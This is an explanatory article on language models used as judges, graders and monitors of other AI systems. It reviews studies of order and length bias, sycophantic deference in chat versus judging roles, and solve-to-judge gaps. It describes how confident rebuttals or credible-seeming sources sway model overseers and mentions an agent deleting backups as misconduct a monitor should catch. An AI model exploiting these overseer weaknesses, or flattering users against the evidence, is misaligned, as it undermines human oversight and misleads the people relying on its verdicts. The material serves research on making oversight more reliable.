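# Do language models become more vulnerable when they oversee other models?

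## Language models as overseers and how to test for an effect of the role

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to text it is given. Developers built these models to answer questions and write, and now also use them to check other models' work. An *overseer* is a language model whose output is a verdict on another system's work.

One kind of overseer is the *monitor*, which reads what an agent does and flags misbehaviour or failure. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands and editing files. If someone asks a coding agent to tidy a folder and it also deletes the backups, the monitor reads the log and raises an alarm. OpenAI runs a monitor over its own internal coding agents. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, it reviews the agents' tool use and internal reasoning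 after sessions end and sends suspicious cases to people.

A *judge* scores an answer or chooses between answers. A shop that wants to replace its customer-service chatbot might ask a judge to compare the old and new bots' replies to the same complaints and pick the better of each pair. A judge is usually called a *grader* when its scores are used for training. The grader marks thousands of attempted solutions, and training makes the graded model more likely to produce whatever earned high marks. A *critic* names specific faults and leaves someone else to weigh them. For example, it might warn a programmer that a proposed change will crash on an empty list. A judge can also preside over a *debate*, in which two models argue over a question such as whether a lease lets the tenant leave early, and each can contradict the other before the judge decides.

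People use models for these jobs mainly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) call human evaluation the gold standard but say it is impractical for many uses. A model can also give reasons for its score, unlike older automatic measures such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference text.

### Weaknesses that models bring to the job

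Language models have faults before anyone makes them overseers. They state falsehoods fluently. They are prone to sycophancy, which means deferring to what a user says or seems to want, against the evidence. They can follow instructions planted in a document by someone other than the person who set the task. Their choices also shift with features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the length of a passage.

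The order of options can change a language model's choice even when it is not judging anyone's work. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model for picking from lists of options, also tested an ordinary language model, gemma4-31b, on the same lists in every rotation. The tasks were simple sorting, such as labelling the sentiment of a text, and the model was right at least 96% of the time. Its choice changed with the order on 0.9% of 106 sentiment items, 2.4% of 82 items about hardware and none of 58 support tickets.

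The most studied weaknesses of language model judges are their sensitivity to the order and length of the answers they compare. This work goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. To test for order, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were close in quality, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. To test for length, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5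 each rated the padded version higher for 91% of the answers, and GPT-4 did so for 9%.

Those models are long obsolete. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 newer judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They measured order bias as the distance between the first-shown answer's win rate and 0.5. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge. These figures suggest that order bias survives in some judges and length bias has nearly gone, though both findings need qualifying.

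The order measure records only a net lean, so a judge that flips towards the first answer on half of its unstable pairs and towards the second on the other half scores zero. Norman and colleagues also counted flips for sixteen of the judges. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, to 17% on JudgeBench, where the items are harder and answers are objectively right or wrong. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern on deliberately misleading pairs, where the weakest judge flipped on 32% and the recent MiniMax models on 12 to 15%.

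The effect of order also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' audit, but on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. In *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to pick a sound machine-learning research design over a copy with a planted flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects. When it chose correctly, its stated reason mentioned the flaw 92% of the time, so the order affected its choices even though it could evidently detect the flaw.

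Some recent work is more reassuring. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that order bias "has almost disappeared" from the 2026 models it tested, and Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, calls it negligible in five judges. But Soumik tested pairs of identical answers, which Zheng and colleagues' judges already called ties in 2023, when their order bias was severe. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, show that tests with identical pairs can miss order bias. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text, but it picked the same slot in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist.

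The figures for length differ even more, sometimes for the same model. Soumik wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, nearly three times as long, and scored each model by the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.44, although both had shown correlations below 0.003 in Norman and colleagues' audit. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. The two scales are not interchangeable, and 50 pairs is a small sample. But Soumik's pairs vary the length while keeping the substance the same, whereas a correlation over ordinary answers does not separate length from everything else that differs between them. Norman and colleagues also warn that they used one prompt template and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have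 it.

People like longer answers too, up to a point, so human preferences make a useful baseline. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found that ten of twelve judges favoured the longer response more often than human annotators did, across seven languages. Judges seem to favour text that looks substantive. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), several of fifteen judges gave credit for an added clause that sounded authoritative but meant nothing, while obvious filler counted against an answer. The frontier judges were close to neutral. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a preference for wordier answers in all five of its 2026 judges. On balance, the better judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but the order of the answers can still sway them on some tasks, and length can sway them when the extra words resemble content.

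### Changing the role and nothing else

All these experiments test models only as judges, so they cannot show whether the role itself has an effect. One possibility is that overseers have the same weaknesses as the same models in other roles, in which case the way to improve oversight is to improve the models.

Overseeing other models may cause a language model to make errors that it wouldn't make in other roles. An overseer reads text that another system has already produced, which often looks confident and finished, and it may accept claims that it would have checked if it were writing the text itself. The text may also have been selected to some extent for getting past the overseer. If the role does add errors, a model that does well in conversation could still fail as a monitor, so developers would have to test it as a monitor.

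The role may also remove errors. A judge has no user to please, and an instruction to look for faults might make a model harder to sway. The effect could differ between kinds of error. For example, acting as a judge could make a model less sycophantic but more trusting of a fluent explanation.

A controlled comparison separates these possibilities. The experimenter gives one model the same content in the overseer role and outside it, then compares the errors. The difference is the *role effect*. To test the effect of a particular pressure, such as a confident tone, the experimenter also needs to run both conditions without that pressure.

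Suppose a model in conversation accepts 10% of a set of false statements when the user puts them neutrally and 30% when the user sounds sure of them. When the same model judges answers containing those statements, it accepts 15% of the neutral ones and 25% of the confident ones. Confidence raises acceptance by 20 percentage points in conversation but only 10 in judging, so the role has halved the model's sensitivity to tone. It has also made the model slightly worse at rejecting the neutral statements. Neither effect can be worked out from the judge's 25% acceptance rate for confident falsehoods alone.

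A judge's error rate doesn't show whether the role had an effect, because the judge may be wrong about a question that would be too hard for it in any role. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between judgment *error*, which comes from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, and judgment *bias*, which comes from features irrelevant to the task. To isolate bias, they take only the comparisons that a judge gets right, add an irrelevant feature such as a made-up citation or a claim of certainty to the worse answer, and count how many verdicts become wrong. Two scoring models had almost the same accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, but the added features overturned 23% of correct verdicts in one and 11% in the other.

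This is clearly better than a raw error rate, but it still compares two versions of the content within a single role. The made-up citation might sway the same model just as much when a user cites it in a chat, so the experimenter has to change the role to find a role effect.

In practice it is hard to change only the model's role. A judging prompt usually has a different layout from a chat message, asks for a different form of answer and may include a scoring guide. Usami and colleagues treat any change to the template, scoring guide or answer-reading software as creating a new judge. Mikhailov and colleagues found that, when they asked for written reasons, judging each criterion in a separate request instead of all together lowered every judge's agreement with human preferences, even though the models' role had not changed. A difference between how a model behaves in chat and as a judge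 could therefore come from details like these. The more convincing experiments change very few words, or try several wordings of each role and check that the difference remains.

### Telling a worse judge from a more lenient one

Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if it counts only mistakes. A model that accepts more wrong answers as a judge than in conversation may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before but accept more answers of both kinds. Signal detection theory can be used to measure these two effects separately.

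The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is correct. The evidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for wrong answers and one, centred on a higher value, for right answers. The judge accepts an answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *decision criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Each centre is d′/2 from the midpoint, so the threshold lies c + d′/2 above the centre for wrong answers and c − d′/2 above the centre for right answers.

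An experimenter can recover both distances from the judge's rejections. The function z turns a share into a distance on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. The share of wrong answers rejected therefore gives c + d′/2, and the share of right answers rejected gives c − d′/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves d′, and averaging them leaves c:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

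c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formulas in this form. A higher d′ means the judge discriminates better, and a lower c means it accepts more readily.

An invented example shows what d′ and c add. A balanced judge rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. The z-scores of these rates are 0.99 and −0.99, so d′ is 1.99 (calculated before rounding, as below) and c is 0. A lenient judge rejects 69% of wrong answers and 7% of right ones. Its z-scores are 0.50 and −1.48, so d′ is 1.97 and c is −0.49. The two judges discriminate almost equally well, but the lenient one accepts 31% of wrong answers, while the balanced one accepts 16%. A third, weak judge also rejects 69% of wrong answers, but it rejects 31% of right ones.

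| Invented judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the answers are right | Accuracy if nine in ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Lenient | 69% | 7% | 1.97 | −0.49 | 81% | 91% |
| Weak | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

The lenient and the weak judge miss the same number of wrong answers, but for different reasons. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because it depends on the share of answers that are right. When most answers are right, the lenient judge is more accurate than the balanced one, even though it misses almost twice as many wrong answers. This matters in practice because most of what a monitor reads is likely to be harmless.

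Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that a model that cannot discriminate needs better training or a better design, while one that discriminates well but responds too freely needs only recalibration. A stricter prompt is the obvious way to recalibrate, but it can also make a model miss real differences. In one of Usami and colleagues' tests, strict instructions cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B preferred one of two equally good answers from 26% to zero. They also cut its success at spotting the smallest real difference in quality from 94% to 50%, because it now called many of those pairs a tie.

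The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, but Cacioli's data suggest that for language models they often are not. In three small models answering trivia questions, the widths differed in all 42 conditions tested. When the widths differ, shifting the threshold alone can slightly change the calculated d′. A large change in c with a tiny change in d′ is therefore good evidence that a role has made a model more lenient, but weak evidence that it has made the model worse at telling right from wrong.

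## The same disagreement put to a chatbot and to a judge

To study sycophancy, *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) took questions on which two language models disagreed and put each disagreement to one of those models in two ways. In the conversational version, a user challenged the answer the model had just given. In the judging version, the model saw its own answer and the challenge side by side and had to pick the correct one. If only the quality of the challenge mattered, the model would side with the challenge equally often in both versions.

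Kim and Khashabi drew 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), LogiQA (logic), MedMCQA (medicine), and MMLU and its harder variant MMLU-Pro (academic subjects). Eight models answered with written reasoning. For each model, Kim and Khashabi found questions on which another model had chosen a different option, and used that model's answer as the challenge. Whenever the tested model was wrong, they picked a challenger that was right. This gave 3,569 disagreements. The tested model's first answer was correct in half of the disagreements for six of the models, in 46% for GPT-4o mini and in 40% for GPT-4.1 nano. The challenges were ordinary attempts at the question, not arguments written to mislead.

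In the conversational version, called a full rebuttal, the user gave the model all of the challenger's reasoning and asked it to choose a final answer in light of that reasoning and its own earlier analysis. In the judging version, the model was given the question and the two responses and had to say which was correct. The model chose the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time after a rebuttal and 43.6% when judging.

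| Model | Challenge wins as rebuttal | Challenge wins in judging | Same, where the model had been right: rebuttal | Same, where the model had been right: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
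| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models gave way less often as judges, though for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini the overall difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave way more often, a statistically significant rise from 37.6% to 46.1%. Much of the average drop comes from the three Llama models, whose rates fell by 25 to 30 percentage points. The mean drop across the other five was only about 4 points.

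A model should give way when the challenge is correct. As judges, the models abandoned fewer correct answers than they did as chatbots facing full rebuttals (31% against 45%), but they also accepted fewer corrections (56% against 66%). Kim and Khashabi subtract the share of right answers abandoned from the share of wrong answers corrected. This net correction was modestly higher for judging (24.6 points) than for full rebuttals (21.1 points).

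If each challenge is treated as an item that the model accepts or rejects, signal detection measures can separate the model's ability to tell good challenges from bad ones (d′) from its reluctance to accept challenges at all (the criterion c). Calculated from each model's rates and then averaged, d′ was 0.64 in conversation and 0.68 in judging, and it fell for three of the eight models. The criterion rose from −0.19 to 0.19. Judging therefore made the models considerably less ready to give way, but hardly any better at telling a good challenge from a bad one. This is still evidence of reduced deference, because the question and the arguments were the same in both versions, so the merits of the challenge cannot explain the extra concessions in conversation.

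### What else differed between the prompts

The two prompts differed in more than the role. The judging prompt required the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, while the rebuttal prompt required it to reply with a letter in a fixed format. Some of the judges' firmness may come from having room to think. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a user's wrong answer to hard logic puzzles in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations. With maximum reasoning, neither model did.

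The order of the responses could also have affected the results, because Kim and Khashabi report no run with the two responses swapped. If a model's own answer always came first, a bias towards the first answer would look like resistance to the challenge. Llama 3.3 70B, which has the largest gap in the table, changed its verdict on a quarter of the harder pairs when Norman and colleagues swapped the order in their audit.

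The judge also saw its own earlier answer, but the prompt did not say whose it was. In conversation the model could tell that the answer was its own, which would probably make it more stubborn. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o committed to a moral judgment 90% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own past view, and 29% of the time when the prompt presented it as a third party's suggestion. The effect was much weaker in five newer models. If anything, this difference between the prompts would have reduced the effect that Kim and Khashabi found.

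The rebuttal's success depended heavily on its wording. A user who wrote only "The answer should be" followed by the option persuaded the model 84.5% of the time, and 75.7% of the time when the model's original answer was correct. The same bare answer succeeded only 24.1% of the time in a formal message that asked the model to assess it alongside its prior analysis. These two conversational versions differ by 60 percentage points, nearly five times the gap between conversation and judging for the full rebuttal. Cutting half of the challenger's reasoning lowered the rebuttal's success rate to 43.3%, about the same as the full version's rate in judging.

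Kim and Khashabi never gave the bare assertion to a judge, so the 84.5% can't be compared directly with the judges' 43.6%, and their experiment can't show how much judging protects a model from an assertive tone. The experiment is fairly good evidence that their judging prompt made most of these models less deferential than a reasoned rebuttal did, but weak evidence about which feature of the prompt was responsible.

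### Whose claim it is

A judging prompt usually presents a claim as one of several responses, whereas in conversation the claim is the user's own. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models MMLU questions together with a wrong opinion. The models agreed with the opinion more often when it began "I believe" than when the prompt attributed it to a third person, by 13.6% on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

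Grammatical person is only part of the explanation. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 21 ways of phrasing an opinion on 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. Accuracy fell most, by 29 percentage points, when a wrong answer was presented as shared ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). But the next largest drop, 16 points, came from a third-person phrasing ("An expert in this area said the answer is X"). Claims credited to ChatGPT had less influence than those credited to other outside sources, which is mildly encouraging for oversight because overseers mostly read the claims of other models.

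Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. They took MMLU-Pro questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim that a plausible wrong option was correct. An unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. An apparently credible source, such as an expert or the output of a lookup tool, swayed them far more than the user did. When the user and such a source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option.

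They also tested whether models give way in order to please. In one condition they told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. In both, they told it that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This comparison is much better controlled than Kim and Khashabi's because only the audience changes. The result is evidence against the explanation that judges resist better because they have nobody to please.

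Shapira and colleagues argue instead that models treat a user's statement as evidence and give it too much weight. If they are right, a judging prompt helps because it presents the statement as one of two anonymous responses. It would not help against a claim that seems better supported. A judge reading an answer that cites a textbook or a tool result might be more vulnerable than a chatbot facing an insistent user.

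Their results also show that a model that resists suggestions can reject correct ones. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers a user suggested and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When a trustworthy source made the suggestions, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also passed up many corrections it had good reason to accept. The judges in Kim and Khashabi's experiment changed in the same direction, but to a lesser degree.

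### Newer models and questions without a set answer

Kim and Khashabi tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 studies test only parts of their comparison. Newer models can be far firmer in conversation. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, a user pressed a wrong answer three times in a row on each of eight current models, with reasoning switched off. The models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. Logical fallacies and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition.

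Models conceded to the user in 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles where they had to combine at least four clues to refute the user. Most of these concessions were on puzzles that the model usually got wrong. The concession rate was 35.5% on those puzzles and 3.5% on puzzles that the model usually got right.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 75.7% from 2025, because Kim and Khashabi kept only questions on which models disagreed, and a single correct answer to such a question may have been a guess. But if newer models rarely concede facts they know, making them judges can do little to reduce their deference on those questions. Any protection the role of judge offers would matter mainly on problems that are hard to check, where an overseer is also most likely to need help.

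The nearest recent parallel to the two frames uses open-ended judgments. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models commented on each post twice, first with the narrator as an unspecified third party and then with the narrator as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical judgments when it addressed the user, GPT-5 dropped 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B dropped 46.3%. The opposite change was rare, at 3.5% for GPT-5 and zero for Claude.

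This agrees with Kim and Khashabi's finding and extends it beyond multiple choice. However, the third-party prompt asked for a comment on the narrator's actions, while the user's message contained only the post, so some criticism may have disappeared because nobody asked for it. The posts also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment shows that models are harsher when they evaluate a third party, but not that they are more accurate. Claude condemned the narrator in 94% of the posts, and some of those verdicts may have been too severe.

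Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a description of the user's background and personality. The description made the models more likely to challenge the user's framing of the problem when they were giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position when they were debating the user as a peer. The tasks changed along with the roles, so the contrast may not be due to the role alone, but it is a reason not to treat all chat as one baseline.

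### Overseers in conversation with the system they review

Judges in these experiments read fixed texts and never had to defend a verdict. In practice, an overseer may have to. For instance, a coding agent can dispute a reviewer's objection and ask for another look, which makes the reviewing model both an overseer and a participant in a conversation.

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and score them from 0 to 10. They then answered each model's criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. The average score rose by 0.42 points with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT. Scores went up for 81% of the papers and down for none, and rejected papers gained as much as the best ones.

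In another of their tests, they rewrote the key claims in the papers themselves in bolder language, and scores fell slightly, by 0.10 points with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT. The referees thus gave no credit for confidence in the paper under review, although they yielded to a confident rebuttal. The rebuttal also answered specific criticisms, which the bolder wording did not, so the effect of its tone can't be separated from the effect of its relevance. Even so, acting as a referee did not stop these models from yielding to an unsupported challenge.

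*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) came closer to one model overseeing another, because language models wrote both the reviews and the authors' rebuttals. It compared the model reviewers' recommendations with ICLR's decisions on 1,963 papers. After reading the rebuttals, the reviewers wrongly accepted more papers and wrongly rejected fewer. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 70.7 to 60.4 for a reviewer instructed to focus on experimental rigour, and it also fell for the other two reviewers tested. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy. The rebuttals could contain clarifications and promises of revision, so some softening was reasonable, but the drop in F1 suggests that the reviewers softened too much.

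A long exchange could add to the problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to personal-advice questions with and without earlier context. A stored profile of the user raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of overly agreeable advice by 45%, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the user still raised Llama 4 Scout's rate by 15%. An overseer that works alongside the same agent for days also builds up context, although the study didn't test oversight.

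These results suggest that the protection in Kim and Khashabi's experiment comes more from the layout of the judging prompt than from the job of judging. They advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. The equivalent for oversight would be to send the original criticism and the reviewed system's reply to a judge that has not taken part in the exchange.

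## Models that can solve a problem but misjudge answers to it

In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, judging made most models firmer but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that a model doesn't fully use its own knowledge when it judges. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *S2J* by having models solve problems and judge other models' responses to the same problems. For each problem, the judge saw one right and one wrong response and had to pick the better one.

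The *solve-to-judge gap* is how often a model misjudges answers to problems it solves correctly, or P(judges wrongly | solves correctly). Sun and colleagues measured it for twelve open models, eight of them trained as judges, on questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% in their main analysis and from 13.9% to 37.3% in their full results, compared with 50% for a judge that tossed a coin.

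In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own. As a judge, it was given one response that answered 10 and another that answered 4. The second response also found f(8) = 2 but then halved the original x-coordinate. Qwen2.5-7B chose the wrong response and called the point (8, 2) incorrect.

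Being able to solve a problem made little difference to whether a model judged answers to it correctly. For all twelve models, the error rate on problems they had solved was only about 3 to 7 percentage points below their overall error rate. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, misjudged 37.3% of the problems it had solved and 40.0% of all problems.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) had noticed this mismatch earlier, in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*. In December 2023, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 answer 905 trivia questions and grade answers from all three models and the weaker Vicuna-13b without an answer key. The researchers also checked the answers by hand. When a model had answered a question correctly itself, they report that it graded answers to that question with 80% to 90% accuracy, but the counts they list give 77% to 79%.

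GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had similar accuracies but differed greatly in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. On questions it could answer, GPT-4 rejected 80% of wrong answers and 21% of right ones, which gives a discriminability (d′) of 1.62. PaLM-2 rejected only 16% of wrong answers and 9% of right ones, for a d′ of 0.34. It was accurate mainly because it accepted nearly every answer and most of them were right.

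### Giving the judge the answer

When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to 92.6–96.5% for the 32-billion-parameter models. They describe this as convergence at about 95%, but the 7-billion-parameter models reached only 82.6–91.5%. Most of the larger models' errors therefore came from not having the correct answer, while the smaller models also had some trouble comparing a response with the answer they were given. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found a similar limit in small judges. The best of the sixteen they tested was right 89.55% of the time across eight benchmarks, even with the reference answer.

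Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well while they judge, but they state this in their introduction without measuring it. Another explanation is that the judge reaches the right answer but gives it too little weight. The judge has no guarantee that its own solution is correct, as it would with a reference answer in the prompt, and a persuasive response may lead it to a different conclusion than it would have reached alone.

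To reduce this gap, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each problem before judging the responses. On problems with a definite answer, half of the reward was for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. The gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, so the "16.2%" reduction in their summary is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 43%.

Rewarding only the verdict reduced the gap to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution increased it to 44.5%. This counts against the idea that judges only need to get better at solving problems, because practice at solving didn't help until training also rewarded the verdict. The model apparently had to learn to base its verdict on its solution. However, some of the improvement may come from the prompt, because the trained model had instructions to solve the problem first, while the untrained model had an ordinary judging prompt with instructions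 to compare the responses.

### How much of the gap is luck

A model that solves a problem once may fail when it tries again, so some of its errors as a judge could come from this inconsistency rather than from the role of judging.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. It always solves 40 of them, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the remaining 20. On the first attempt it gets 40 + 20 = 60 right. If it tries those 60 again, it solves the 40 easy ones but only 10 of the other 20, so it fails on 10 of 60, or 17%. A solve-to-judge gap of 25% would exceed the model's ordinary inconsistency by only 8 percentage points.

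More generally, if p is the model's chance of solving a given problem, then of the problems it solves on the first attempt, the share it fails on the second is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of p. In the example, this is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%. But a judge choosing between two responses can guess correctly after a failed attempt. If it guessed at random on the 10 problems it failed the second time, it would misjudge about 5 of the 60, or 8%. The right baseline would lie between 8% and 17%, depending on how often the model's mistake matches the wrong response.

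Sun and colleagues sampled answers with a good deal of randomness, so a model could fail on a second attempt at a problem it had already solved. They do not report how often this happens, but their figures give an upper limit, because the rate can't exceed the model's overall failure rate. The two rates are equal only if every problem is equally hard for the model. When difficulty varies, the problems a model solves the first time are easier than average, so it fails them less often on a second attempt.

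RRM-32B, one of the specially trained judges, solved 97.3% of the MATH problems, so on a second attempt it should fail at most 2.7% of those it had solved. It misjudged answers to 5.6% of them. For the smaller RRM-7B, the limit was 7.8% and the share misjudged was 12.3%. With at most 512 problems per model, these differences come to a few dozen verdicts, but they suggest that inconsistency alone doesn't explain the misjudgments. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the limit (34.0%) was slightly higher than the share misjudged (33.7%). Inconsistency could account for all of that model's misjudgments only if it found every problem equally hard, which is unlikely.

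The evidence therefore supports the claim that at least some models are worse at judging answers than at solving problems, but it doesn't support a gap as large as the headline figures. Having each model solve every problem twice would give a much better estimate of the gap.

### Judging as silent re-solving

A judge without an answer key may have to work out the answer itself, whether or not it writes down its working. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model, which predicts that a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is limited by its ability to solve the problem.

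Suppose a question has k possible answers. The judge silently answers it, choosing the right answer with probability p and otherwise picking each of the k − 1 wrong answers with equal probability. It accepts a response only if the response matches its own answer, so it accepts a right response with probability p and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)/(k − 1).

Chen and colleagues measure discrimination by the AUC, which is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In their model,

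AUC = ½ [1 + p − (1 − p)/(k − 1)]

With four options and p = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the AUC is 0.80. If p falls to 0.25, it accepts 25% of each and the AUC is 0.5. With free-text answers, two independent mistakes rarely match, so the AUC approaches (1 + p)/2. The formula gives a ceiling because the AUC is lower when the scores contain random noise or the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

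To test the ceiling, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku solve problems unaided and also score answers from Haiku. A simple AUC can overstate how well a judge evaluates answers, because the judge could score well just by recognising easy questions, which have more right answers. So where they had several answers to the same question, they compared those answers only with each other. This lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.855 to 0.735.

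| Task | Judge | Solves unaided | Predicted ceiling (AUC) | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA, four options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA, four options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

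The ceiling held in four of the five cases. The exception was Haiku on GPQA, which had only one answer per question, so the observed AUC may be too high. Chen and colleagues also suggest that reading a candidate's reasoning could make a judge better at solving the problem while grading than it is unaided. Sun and colleagues' explanation is the opposite, and neither group measured the effect directly.

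Within a single model, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones did rise with solving ability. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% of the GPQA questions and had an AUC of 0.76 when judging answers to them. On research mathematics, it solved only 8%, partly because most of its attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer, and its AUC was 0.31.

But staying under a ceiling is a fairly weak test, and some judges fell far below it. Haiku solved more factual questions than Sonnet but judged them less well, perhaps because it was grading its own answers and repeated its own mistakes. The small MiMo-7B solved 42% of the GPQA questions, for which the formula allows an AUC of up to 0.61, but its AUC was only 0.47. Solving ability seems necessary but not sufficient for good judging on these tasks, so a solve-to-judge gap is still possible.

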